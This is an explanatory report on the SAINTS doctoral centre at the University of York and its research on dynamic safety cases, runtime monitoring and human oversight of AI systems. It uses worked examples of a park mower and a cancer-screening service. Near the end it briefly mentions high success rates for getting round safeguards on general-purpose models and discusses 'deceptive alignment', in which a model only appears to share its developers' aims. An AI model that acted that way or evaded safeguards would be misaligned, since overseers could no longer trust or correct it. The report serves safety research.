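# SAINTS at the University of York: research on the lifelong safety assurance of autonomous systems

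## What the centre is and what it studies

SAINTS is a doctoral training centre at the University of York whose students research the safety of systems that use AI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, pays for it, and Ibrahim Habli, a professor at York, directs it. The first students started in September 2024. The centre recruits from computer science, engineering, mathematics, health sciences, economics, law, philosophy and sociology. Its students all work on how to justify the belief that an AI system is safe, and how to keep justifying it as the system's surroundings change during use.

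The centre studies AI-enabled autonomous systems, which use AI to make or carry out decisions with limited human control, such as a driverless train or a diagnostic tool. Its idea of safety comes mostly from engineering, where the word refers to harm to people. General research on machine-learning safety plays a smaller part. The reading list for applicants on the University of York's *SAINTS CDT* (centre for doctoral training) FAQ page begins with twelve works. Two are surveys of open problems in machine-learning safety, and members of the SAINTS team co-wrote six, including a paper on AI for treating sepsis.

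### Hazards and safety cases

Safety engineers begin with hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm to people. A mower blade spinning within reach of somebody's foot is a hazard even if nobody is hurt. Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In many industries, that work produces a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), a paper from York, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a rigorous body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context.

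For example, a town council might want a robot mower to cut the grass in a public park. The main claim of the safety case would be that the mower is acceptably safe to cut grass in this park, in daylight, with an attendant watching. The argument would be that the council's engineers have found the hazards and that each has a control that works. The evidence would be test results for the controls.

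| Hazard | Claim about the control | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blade turns while a person is within reach | A camera and an AI model recognise the person and stop the blade in time | 3,000 staged approaches, no misses | The model stays the same, and visitors approach as the testers did |
| The mower tips over with the blade running | A tilt sensor cuts the motor | Bench tests of the sensor and brake | The sensor stays in working order |
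| The mower leaves the grass and heads for a path | The attendant presses a remote stop | Timed drills with attendants | An attendant is there and paying attention |

A real case would list many more hazards and need evidence that the list was complete, because the argument fails if the engineers have overlooked one.

Even the strongest-looking evidence in the table supports only a limited conclusion. Let p be the chance that the model misses a person on any one approach. If the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.001. The council can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model misses no more than about one approach in a thousand, but only for the model it tested and approaches like those it staged.

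Safety researchers use the term sociotechnical system for the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. For the mower, these include the attendant in the last row, the visitors and the council's staffing rules. *Assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments*, a conference paper, recommends that developers study how all the elements of such a system interact, instead of concentrating on one of them. This helps to explain why a centre for AI safety would recruit lawyers and sociologists.

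### Origins, funding and size

SAINTS grew out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which the university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, set up in 2018. According to the foundation, the programme's team saw a need for PhD graduates who could build on its methods for assuring machine learning (AMLAS) and autonomous systems (SACE). The money came from a national competition for doctoral centres in AI, in which UKRI (2023) invited 32 teams to turn their outlines into full proposals after panel meetings in April of that year. York's team consisted of Habli and ten colleagues, all from the university.

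Twelve centres shared £117 million in funding, an average of just under £10 million each, according to the University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023). York published this announcement on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. In December it published *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023).

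The centre plans to take 60 students in five yearly cohorts of about twelve, which implies a target of about 36 for the three intakes from 2024 to 2026. Recruitment for the second cohort seems to have taken two rounds. An earlier edition of the University of York's *SAINTS CDT* questions page listed selection events for March 2025, and the later edition gave a new deadline in May and an event in June, which suggests that the first round left places open. The University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence* lists a closing date of 7 January 2026 for 2026 entry. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* gives the usual application window as November to January, so applications for the fourth cohort, due to start in September 2027, fall in the winter of 2026–27.

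For 2025 entry, York quoted a minimum tax-free stipend of £19,237 a year. For 2026–27, it offered £31,000 to students with home fee status, under a pilot scheme called TechExpert, and £21,000 to all other students. York also pays the tuition fees.

The programme lasts four years for full-time students. Taught courses and team work take up much of the first six months, and students without programming skills attend a "boot camp" before that. York says the centre has more than thirty partners, including international companies, government bodies, regulators and charities. The partners supply data and case studies, and they take students on "research exchanges", which are periods of work in industry or the public sector.

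### What "lifelong" means

SAINTS first stood for "Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems" and now stands for "Safe Artificial INTelligence Systems". The old name still appears in places, such as an introduction that Habli recorded for a student's podcast in October 2025. The new name sounds broader because it drops "lifelong" and "autonomous", but the research agenda has hardly changed. York still describes the centre's focus as lifelong safety assurance, and the items in its two research themes are the same as before, except that the main course page now uses "AI" instead of "AI-AS" ("AS" for autonomous systems).

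The 2023 proposal, which UKRI published in summary, explains "lifelong" by describing what changes after a system goes into use. The model may change, because its developers retrain it offline or because it keeps learning online. Users adapt their behaviour. Organisations learn how well the technology performs and adjust their policies, which often changes how much trust, responsibility and autonomy they give it. The proposal's example is the move from human-supervised to fully autonomous driving.

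Each of these changes would undo a different part of the mower's safety case. Suppose first that the manufacturer sends out a new version of the camera model, trained on pictures from other parks. It may well be better on average, but the 3,000 staged approaches tested the old version, and a model that improves overall can get worse at a specific task, such as recognising a person who is lying down.

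Now suppose the mower, its model and the test results stay the same, but the visitors change. In the first summer they keep their distance, and people come close to the mower about ten times a year. With a miss rate of at most one in a thousand, the council should expect no more than 0.01 misses a year. By the third summer everybody knows the mower stops for people, and children have made a game of it. With a thousand close approaches a year, the limit rises to one expected miss a year. Even that figure assumes that children at play approach the mower as the testers did, which they probably don't.

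Meanwhile, after two years without an accident, the council moves the attendant to other work. The third row of the table now has no control, and the main claim describes an arrangement that no longer exists.

An approval before release can cover only the model, users and staffing at that time. Conventional safety management partly addresses this, since it generally calls for a new review when engineers modify a machine. A new camera model would count as a modification, but children's games would not, and engineers might never hear about a staffing decision. Some industries already go further. In the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, the British air traffic service NATS says one reason for its support is that its own systems need approval and then continual assessment. Habli said when the funding came through that methods for dealing with safety already exist and that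 nobody needs to reinvent the wheel. That is fair for the first three columns of the table, but the fourth poses a harder research problem, because somebody has to notice when an assumption has stopped being true.

### The two research themes

The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* page lists the agenda under two themes, in short phrases without definitions. The mower example can fill in some of the detail.

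The first theme, the "life-long safety of AI", has five items. One is safety-driven design and training for evolving contexts, where developers use the hazards to guide how they build and train the model. They would treat a missed child as far worse than a needless stop, and would prepare the model for seasons and crowds it has not yet encountered. Another is testing for open and uncertain operating environments. Nobody can list in advance everything that may turn up in a park, so testers have to decide which sample of situations is enough, and what the mower should do when it encounters something outside that sample.

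The next item, safe retraining and continual learning, covers two ways a model can change. In retraining, developers update the model offline on new data and can test the new version before releasing it. In continual learning, the model updates itself while in use, so developers may have no chance to test the changes before they take effect.

The theme also covers proactive monitoring procedures and dynamic safety cases. Runtime monitoring means measuring a system and its surroundings in use to detect when an assumption of the safety case no longer holds. For example, a weekly count of close approaches would have detected the children's game. A dynamic safety case links its claims to this kind of data so that its owners check and revise it during the system's life. The last item, ongoing assurance of societal and ethical acceptability, covers more than injury. It includes, for example, whether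 a system's errors affect some groups more than others, a concern that the 2023 proposal raised about AI in cancer screening.

The second theme is the "safety of increasingly autonomous AI", and its four items concern the people who work with the machine. The first is understanding human-AI interaction to design safe joint cognitive systems, which are sets of people and machines that researchers treat as one unit that perceives, decides and acts. On this view, the attendant and the mower should be designed together, since a good camera with an inattentive attendant may do worse than a mediocre one with an alert attendant. The second item is the safe transition of control between human and AI, or handover. The attendant needs time to see a problem and press the stop button, and timed drills measure this only for people who know they are in a drill.

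York pairs effective human oversight with explainability, presumably because a supervisor can correct a system only if they have some understanding of what it is doing and why. The theme's last topic is preserving human autonomy and responsibility. If the mower injures someone after the council has moved the attendant, the council, the manufacturer and the attendant's manager all had a part in it. Deciding who should answer for the injury takes legal and moral argument as well as engineering.

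The themes overlap. For example, if a council withdraws a machine's attendant, it changes the system after release, which belongs to the first theme, and makes the machine more autonomous, which belongs to the second.

### From theme to project

The listed themes show what SAINTS intends to study, but they determine individual projects less directly than in many doctoral programmes. Applicants do not propose a supervisor, and York defines the projects only after making offers. The student and supervisors then agree on a topic based on the student's skills and interests, the team's approach to the theme, and the available data sets and case studies. Some of the nine themes may therefore have several projects and others none.

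The centre's advertisements are weak evidence of what its students do. The one for 2026 entry names transport, healthcare and national security as sectors where graduates might work, but gives no project titles. York also advertises doctoral places with a fixed subject, such as *Safety of AI for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. The holder of that place would work in the Institute for Safe Autonomy, the building that also houses SAINTS, but an advertisement from the institute does not necessarily come from SAINTS.

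York's research papers need similar care because the institute also houses the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. According to the University of York, the Centre leads the institute's research on assurance, while SAINTS is a PhD programme. The two share senior staff, and the first priority in the University of York's *Our research priorities*, "Lifelong safety assurance of AI-enabled autonomous systems", was also the original name of SAINTS.

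The most reliable sign of student work is an author's stated affiliation together with the centre's grant number, EP/Y030540/1. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter, McDermid and colleagues, 2025) gives both. One of its five authors, Poppy Fynes, lists SAINTS as an affiliation; three belong to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy and one to a law school in Leeds. The paper is evidence that a SAINTS student has worked on railways, but much weaker evidence of which ideas in it were the student's. Topics also appear in less formal sources, such as the podcast *The Silver lAIning Series* (2025), in which Prenika Anand, who joined in the first cohort, described a project on the psychological safety of AI for older adults. Completed theses will take longer, since the first full-time students finish their four years in September 2028.

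## Keeping a safety case true after deployment

Nobody had a reason to reopen the mower's safety case when its visitors and staffing changed. A dynamic safety case would give its owners a reason to do so, because its claims are tied to data from use. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center worked out the idea with Habli in a 2015 paper, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, using an aviation example. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a set of slides about the paper, Habli divides the work into four steps: identify, monitor, analyse and respond.

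### How a dynamic safety case works

The owners first look for "assurance deficits", the points where the argument rests on something uncertain. They link each one to a variable in the system or its surroundings. For the mower, one variable is the weekly number of close approaches. The owners then collect data from operation, maintenance and incident reports. Some of this data should be leading indicators, such as near misses, which change before anyone gets hurt.

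Next, the owners compare the data with thresholds. If a variable crosses its threshold, confidence falls in the claim that depends on it and in any larger claim that rests on that claim. Habli suggests using Bayesian reasoning to calculate the new confidence but leaves the method open. Finally, the owners change the system, the argument or both, preferably by rules they wrote in advance. Habli gives two examples for software that manages the argument. If traffic becomes denser than the case assumed, the software deletes the parts of the argument that relied on the lower density. If confidence in a claim falls below a set level, it creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence.

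Safety engineers differ on how new it is to update a safety case after deployment. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describe traditional cases as static. Engineers write them to win approval, and on this view an argument that needs changing after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe engineers developing the safety case from the start of a project until the system's retirement. The first description may be right about practice and the second about principle. According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, standards require revisions but give little guidance on making them, and a single change can have a "ripple effect" on requirements, arguments and evidence elsewhere in the case.

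Monitoring alone does not solve this. If a counter on the mower recorded a hundredfold rise in close approaches, the council would learn little unless somebody knew that the claim about the camera depended on that number. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) therefore derives the monitors from the argument. An engineer goes through each claim and piece of evidence, asks what foreseeable event in operation could defeat it, and uses the answer to define a monitor, a criterion and a trigger.

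One claim in their self-driving example is that the object detector meets its safety requirement. The monitor counts the pedestrians that vehicles across the fleet fail to detect, the criterion is misses per 1,000 miles, and the trigger is a rate 10% above the one in testing. The detector did comfortably better in testing than the requirement demanded, so the trigger goes off while the fleet still meets the requirement. An investigation follows, which may show that the trigger was wrong. The owners then either record a rebuttal, for example that other sensors made up for the shortfall, or act. They might lower the vehicles' speed, keep them out of some areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet.

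Hawkins and Ryan Conmy leave evaluating their method in real operation to later work. Denney and Pai, at Ames, have since linked safety measurements to the risk model behind a system's protective design (*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, 2024). Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues propose connecting the safety case to the software operators use to monitor remote vehicles (*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, 2024).

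### What York's earlier methods contribute

A dynamic safety case has to start from a sound one, and York has three methods for building it. One of them, AMLAS, is for machine-learning components, such as a model that reads medical scans. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable outlines for the safety argument and a process for gathering evidence during development. The process has six stages and assumes offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release (*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, 2023). It does not cover models that keep learning in use.

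SACE covers the whole system in its environment. An accurate scan reader can still do harm if a clinic has nobody to act on its results, and engineers would use SACE's eight stages to look for such problems. Hawkins explains in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* that the AMLAS safety case fits inside the SACE one. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for "complex but known design domains", so it is not suited to environments that engineers cannot describe beforehand.

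The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument of 2025 combines technical and social claims in one safety case. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) sketch how the parts of such a case fit together. Separate arguments cover the model and the wider system, while an ethics argument treats safety as one principle alongside fairness, privacy and transparency. This gives a claim about fairness a definite place in the case, but somebody still has to decide which measurement would show that the claim was no longer true.

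### A cancer-screening service

The SAINTS proposal, as UKRI summarised it, gives the example of an AI-enabled cancer-screening service that has to adapt to regional differences in care and to new medical knowledge. The figures below are invented. The service screens 50,000 people a year, of whom 8 in every 1,000 have cancer. In testing, the model found 85% of cancers, a proportion that doctors call its sensitivity. The dynamic safety case might include these rows:

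| Assumption | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds 85% of cancers | Cancers that come to light in people the model cleared | 22 misses per 100 cancers | Doctors read every scan until engineers find the cause |
| Scans resemble those in the tests | Brightness, contrast and scanner type | 2% of a week's scans outside the tested range | Two doctors read the unusual scans |
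| The model works equally well in every region | Sensitivity by region | One region 10 points below the rest | Developers retest on that region's scans |
| Clinics run the tested software | Version number on each report | Any unapproved version | The clinic stops automated reading |

Suppose new scanners arrive and the model's sensitivity falls from 85% to 75%. The service needs three months, or 12,500 screenings, to see 100 people with cancer. The model would then miss about 25 of them instead of 15, but the number varies by chance. If 22 or more missed cancers trigger an alarm, a batch of this size would trigger a false alarm about 4% of the time when sensitivity is still 85%, and would fail to reveal a drop to 75% about 21% of the time.

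The real delay is much longer, because the service learns of a missed cancer only when the patient develops symptoms or returns for another screening. If that takes two years, the service will have missed about 90 extra cancers by the time it has the results for its first 100.

An average can hide a fall in sensitivity within one group. If sensitivity drops by ten points for a tenth of patients, such as those from one region or ethnic group, the overall figure moves only from 85% to 84%. The service would need 125,000 screenings, or two and a half years, to reach 100 cancers in that group.

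Monitoring brightness and contrast, as in the second row of the table, would detect a change sooner, since new scanners would alter the images in the first week. But the model may still read the altered images well, and it may get worse for reasons that don't affect brightness or contrast. An alert is best treated as a reason to test the model on scans from the new machines whose diagnoses are known. That test might take weeks instead of years.

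### Which evidence survives retraining

The developers respond by retraining the model on scans from the new machines. Under Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method, a software update is possible counter-evidence, because the claims about development and testing refer to the old version. Much of the safety case may still hold. The list of hazards still applies, although engineers should check whether the new version adds any. Records of how quickly clinics follow up suspicious scans remain valid evidence, provided the new model does not flag so many that staff cannot keep up. The archive of test scans remains usable if the developers kept it out of the training data and its scans still resemble those of current patients. The developers have to run the test on that archive again, because the old model's scores do not apply to the new one.

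They should also compare the two versions scan by scan. If the old model found 850 of the 1,000 cancers in the archive and the new one finds 870, the net gain of 20 may combine 60 newly found cancers with 40 newly missed ones. If most of those 40 come from one region, retraining has made the service worse there.

Claims about rare failures are the hardest to rebuild. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p for small p because ln(0.05) is about −3. Supporting a failure rate below p with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3/p trials without a failure. For the mower's limit of one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 approaches. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7/p.

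Suppose the screening service wants to claim that its software attaches a result to the wrong patient less than once in 100,000 screenings. It needs about 300,000 screenings without such an error, which would take six years. If the developers replace the software every year, each version is used for 50,000 screenings. Even if none of them has an error, they support only the weaker claim of less than 6 in 100,000. To reuse the earlier years' evidence, the developers have to show that their changes could not have affected how the software matches results to patients. That is easier if they keep the matching software separate from the model.

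### Continual learning and open environments

With continual learning, a screening model that updated every working day, 250 times a year, would change about 60 times while the service saw 100 cancers, so the count of misses would reflect the average performance of about 60 different models. The model would also train on its missed cancers as if it had been correct, because the records list those patients as healthy until the cancers are found.

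The safety case for such a system would have to make claims about the updating procedure. It might require every update to pass a fixed test before taking effect, and the service to keep the last approved model in reserve. With these limits, continual learning is close to frequent, automated retraining. The fixed test would become less reliable over time, because the procedure keeps whichever updates happen to pass it.

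Open environments cause problems even for a model that never changes. McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting HAZOP, a method in which engineers use prompts such as "omission" and "too much" to imagine failures. In the adapted version, engineers would take a general weakness of AI models, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, and ask what problems it could cause in a particular place. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs with the same meaning are the same size, because size affects how far away the car can detect them.

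Testers can also estimate how much they have left out. Suppose they sort 12,500 scans by scanner type, implants, past surgery and so on, and 25 combinations turn up exactly once. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing gives the chance that the next scan shows a combination they have never seen as about 25/12,500, or 0.2%. For this service, that is about 100 patients a year at first. The estimate holds only while the mix of patients stays the same.

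### Rare failures and one-sided arguments

Monitoring may give no warning of a failure that happens once in ten years. Habli answers that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually exists but is hard to find, complicated to analyse or a low priority for somebody. This view partly reflects hindsight, since after an accident an investigator knows which of many faint signals to look for. A team that watches 50 indicators, each with the 4% false-alarm rate of the screening example, should expect an average of two false alarms each time it checks them all.

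Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, would rely less on evidence about the model. The typical target they give for critical computer systems is less than one failure in a billion demands, which by the 3/p rule would take three billion trials without a failure to demonstrate. They argue that testing cannot reach that level, and that nobody understands the inside of a machine-learning model well enough to provide the remaining assurance. They would surround the model with simpler systems that engineers can assure by conventional means. In the screening service, a barcode check could guard against mixed-up results, but a missed cancer is much harder to guard against because the guard would have to recognise cancer. They accept that many guards need AI to perceive their surroundings, and for these they suggest using several different models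 and restricting each to narrow conditions.

The argument in a safety case may also be one-sided, because people write safety cases to win acceptance and may leave out their doubts. Habli's slides quote the inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which criticised "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety". Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice. Supporters have justified safety cases with theory and "plausible, common-sense arguments", according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, but neither measures whether safety cases prevent accidents.

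York's main reply is to have engineers write the opposing argument as well. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method requires engineers to state in advance what would defeat their claims. But an owner who wants to keep a system running could still dismiss one alarm after another as an isolated case. Independent reviewers would make this harder. McDermid and colleagues see merit in going further and having a "red team", which looks for faults in the system, present a rival "risk case" to the regulator. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant to replace safety cases. Habli co-wrote both papers, so the question seems to be open at York.

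### General-purpose models

McDermid and colleagues use the term "downstream" for safety work on one use in one setting, and "upstream" for work on a general-purpose model before anyone knows all its uses. A hospital that adapts a language model to draft screening letters can write a downstream safety case. One hazard would be a letter telling a patient with cancer that nothing is wrong. The model's developer cannot list hazards this way, so it tests for dangerous capabilities instead, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon.

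The two traditions differed widely in early 2025. McDermid and colleagues noted that downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours, while in published tests of general-purpose models, attempts to get round safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used, which upstream tests largely leave out.

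McDermid and colleagues conclude that safety cases for these models must be dynamic, because the models change so quickly. But engineers do most traditional safety analysis by hand, which is impossible at this scale and speed. They suggest automated tools, perhaps including general-purpose models that search for failures. Using models to check other models could lead to common-mode failure, a danger the researchers also raise, in which two parts fail in the same way at the same time. Two models trained on the same data probably share some weaknesses, so one may fail to detect the other's mistakes.

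Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, identify further difficulties. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it, so they cannot identify all the hazards at the outset. Monitoring is harder when there is no agreed right answer to compare the output with. A supplier may also update the model without notice, leaving the hospital with test results for a model it no longer uses. Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to live measurements, building on an earlier scheme for "Dynamic Safety-Case Management Systems". The hospital could also rerun its own tests every week, or require advance notice of updates in its contract.

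SAINTS has entered this debate through a paper by Shaun Feakins and colleagues, which acknowledges the centre's grant. Feakins is presumably a student, and the co-authors Habli and Phillip Morgan are on the centre's staff. They criticise the safety cases that researchers have sketched for the most capable models. In those cases, the argument for releasing a model is mostly that tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. Their own example covers the danger of a model helping with weapons of mass destruction and that of "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger they set out controls during development, at release and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on various models, so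 the example shows how to build a case but not that any particular model is safe.

They also run into a problem with how risk is calculated. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and if the severity of human extinction is infinite, even a negligible probability is intolerable. Feakins and colleagues turn to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. It is not clear that this helps, because if the harm is infinite, so is the value of making it less likely, and no precaution costs too much. Somebody would have to set a finite value for the harm or a separate limit on its probability. Developers cannot get that limit from experience in use if the first failure might be the catastrophe. For such systems, Bloomfield and Rushby would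 monitor for near misses, so that people can impose controls before a model reaches a critical stage of development or deployment.

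## Sharing control and responsibility between people and AI

Many safety cases depend on a person, such as the mower's attendant, stepping in when the AI fails. The second SAINTS theme is whether people can do that job. It starts from the idea of a joint cognitive system, in which people and machines count as one unit. In *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2023) trace this idea to the 1980s. On this view, people and technology use knowledge of each other to plan and adjust their actions.

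A handover transfers control at a particular moment, as when a driver takes over from the software. Human oversight is a continuing duty to watch the system or check its advice, with the power to overrule it. Explainability is how well people can get understandable reasons for a system's output. An overseer may need those reasons, but having them doesn't give the overseer the time or authority to act. Human autonomy is people's ability to make their own decisions, and responsibility concerns who must answer for the results. A doctor who approves an AI system's advice without being able to check it has responsibility but little autonomy.

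### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The driving software, which relied on machine learning, misclassified both Herzberg and her path and predicted the crash too late to avoid it (Habli and McDermid, *AI Safety*, 2024). A human operator in the car was meant to monitor the road and the software. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, named the operator's failure to do so as the probable cause and listed weaknesses in the software's design and risk assessment as contributing factors.

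The software did not recognise the danger, so it could not prompt a handover in time. Safety therefore depended on oversight by the operator, who had to notice without a warning that the software was wrong. Habli and McDermid say that Uber's safety culture and the complex interaction between operator and car raised the risk of automation complacency, a person's tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it usually works.

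Human monitors are a weak safeguard because they become more complacent as the machine improves. Suppose the mower's camera misses one person in 1,000, and the attendant catches nine out of ten misses. Both safeguards fail on one approach in 10,000. The manufacturer then improves the camera until it misses only one person in 5,000. After months with nothing to do, the attendant catches only four misses in ten. Both safeguards now fail on 1.2 approaches in 10,000, slightly more than before, even though the camera is five times better. An engineer who assumed that the attendant was as alert as ever would have predicted 0.2 in 10,000.

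Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, point out that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. A car at 40 miles per hour covers about 18 metres in a second. The driver is formally back in charge but, with so little warning, can do almost nothing.

### Hazards between the parts of a system

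Engineers who study only the machine may overlook these problems. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstrator projects from the York programme that preceded SAINTS. Seven were in health and social care, four in the car industry and three at sea, and the rest ranged from mining to space. The reviewers looked for where each project had taken a "human-centred" approach, meaning that it studied how people, technology and organisations affect one another. They then judged where one would have helped.

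Only one project had used a method for understanding the wider work system. To prepare an AI tool for the Welsh Ambulance Service, its team observed and interviewed staff and analysed people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings together. Consulting stakeholders was more common. Some teams also used "human-centred" loosely. One built a neural network to predict how quickly a driver would take over from an automated car, and called its framework human-centred. Preston and colleagues disagreed because the project considered the driver and the AI but not the system around them.

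Their example of a wider system is an autonomous ship together with the ports, docking, maintenance and navigation services it depends on. Hazards can arise from how these parts fit together, even if each works as designed. For instance, a ship might steer correctly into harbour with nobody on deck to take a rope from the mooring team, who expect someone to be there.

Preston and colleagues warn that operators who supervise several ships from shore may lose skills, have a poor sense of what is happening and become overloaded. If each ship needs the operator's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others, an operator with six ships would have two or more needing it at once about 3% of the time, rising to about 12% with twelve ships. A storm would make these overlaps more frequent by affecting many ships together.

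The review is better evidence of what the projects left out than of the consequences. For example, the reviewers could not tell whether the team behind a project on fruit-picking robots had considered the full system. They concluded that the team could have missed some hazards, but did not identify any that it had missed.

### Taking patients off ventilators

York researchers have studied in detail the shared decision of when to take an intensive-care patient off a ventilator. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back, which happens after 10–20% of planned removals and increases the risk of death. If they wait too long, the patient may develop pneumonia or muscle weakness.

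In *Contextual design requirements for decision-support tools involved in weaning patients*, Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2024) examined where an AI tool could help. They interviewed three intensive-care doctors for an hour each, and reviewed guidance the doctors recommended and five articles chosen from 767 search results. They used these sources to map the steps of weaning, the mental work in each step and the flow of information around the ward.

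The hardest mental work for doctors was assessing whether a patient was ready for the next step. The consultant formally makes the decision, but other staff are involved. Nurses report how well the patient has been coughing, which the electronic record does not show, and physiotherapists may adjust the ventilator. Units rarely remove tubes overnight, when fewer staff are there to deal with complications. Three of the study's seven design requirements are that staff know who is responsible for using the tool and when, that the tool follows the patient's progress over time, and that its suggestions take account of staffing.

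The study is a starting point, based on three interviews in the National Health Service (NHS). The researchers did not watch anyone at work or interview nurses or physiotherapists, although they expect both groups to use such tools.

Jia and colleagues built a model that predicts whether a patient is ready to come off the ventilator, using 25 pieces of information such as heart rate and blood pressure. The usual explanation of such a model ranks all 25 by their influence on the prediction. Clinicians ask broader questions, such as whether the patient's blood has the right acid balance, whether they are getting enough oxygen, whether their lungs and circulation are working well enough, and whether they are in a suitable mental state. The researchers therefore grouped the 25 items under similar headings. Experts often rely on few cues (two to six for radiologists, in one study the researchers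 cite), and irrelevant information can make their decisions worse.

They also tried a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to be different for the model to change its answer. For one patient who was not ready, the example changed nine items, including the proportion of oxygen in the air from the ventilator, which fell from 100% to 40%. A doctor can learn something about the model from this example but should not read it as a treatment plan, because turning down the oxygen would change the model's input without improving the patient's lungs.

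Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations should be timely and selective, come in several types and levels of detail, and allow the user to ask for more. They derived these requirements from research on expertise and communication and planned to test them with clinicians.

### Whether explanations improve oversight

Explanations are meant to help clinicians accept good advice for good reasons and spot bad advice, and clinicians ask for them. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports an experiment in which doctors held mock consultations with actors. The diabetes doctors had to decide whether to prescribe insulin, and the obstetricians whether to advise a caesarean. Each doctor saw three cases, each with a different arrangement picked at random from six, which ranged from no AI to a chatbot that had already agreed a decision with the patient. The AI was a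 mock-up with answers written in advance, and in one case for each specialty its recommendation went against clinical guidance.

The doctors generally preferred a version that gave relevant facts, such as the risk of a complication, without recommending anything. Bare recommendations made them uncomfortable, and they wanted to know which guidelines or research the output was based on. Too much material also caused problems, and one doctor complained of having to go "nit picking" through a chatbot's conversation for information.

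*Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* compares three displays for a model that predicts whether a patient will need a breathing tube. Clinicians found a type of heatmap the most useful, but their preferences are weaker evidence than their actions, and this finding does not establish that the heatmap helped them catch the model's errors. Jia and colleagues cite research in which explanations had little effect on how users responded to a system, and a review that found little evidence that AI advice improves clinicians' diagnoses.

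An explanation can even make oversight worse while appearing to help. In a hypothetical example, a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100. Without explanations, doctors accept 72 of the 90 right answers and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 81 of the right answers and 7 of the wrong ones. They agree with the tool more often and would probably report more trust in it, but they accept nearly twice as many errors. To find out whether explanations improve oversight, researchers have to include wrong advice and compare how often people reject it with and without an explanation.

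The benefit of an explanation also depends on how much time people have to use it. An intensive-care team may have hours to question a prediction, but nobody could have read an explanation in the last second before the Tempe crash. Even a good explanation of one prediction may not reveal a general weakness in the tool, such as a lack of similar patients in its training data, so Lawton and colleagues want suppliers to tell clinicians what a tool is for, where its developers tested it and what its training data left out.

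### Who answers for the decision

In Tempe, the person closest to the accident faced the legal consequences. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* (Brand, 2026). Brand, a medical adviser, asks whether the engineers, the safety managers or the officials who allowed the tests were also responsible.

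Lawton and colleagues fear that doctors could end up in the operator's position. They call such a person a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer chip. In their example, an AI tool recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept or reject the advice, but may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups. NHS guidance leaves the final decision with the professional, who may be legally accountable for it.

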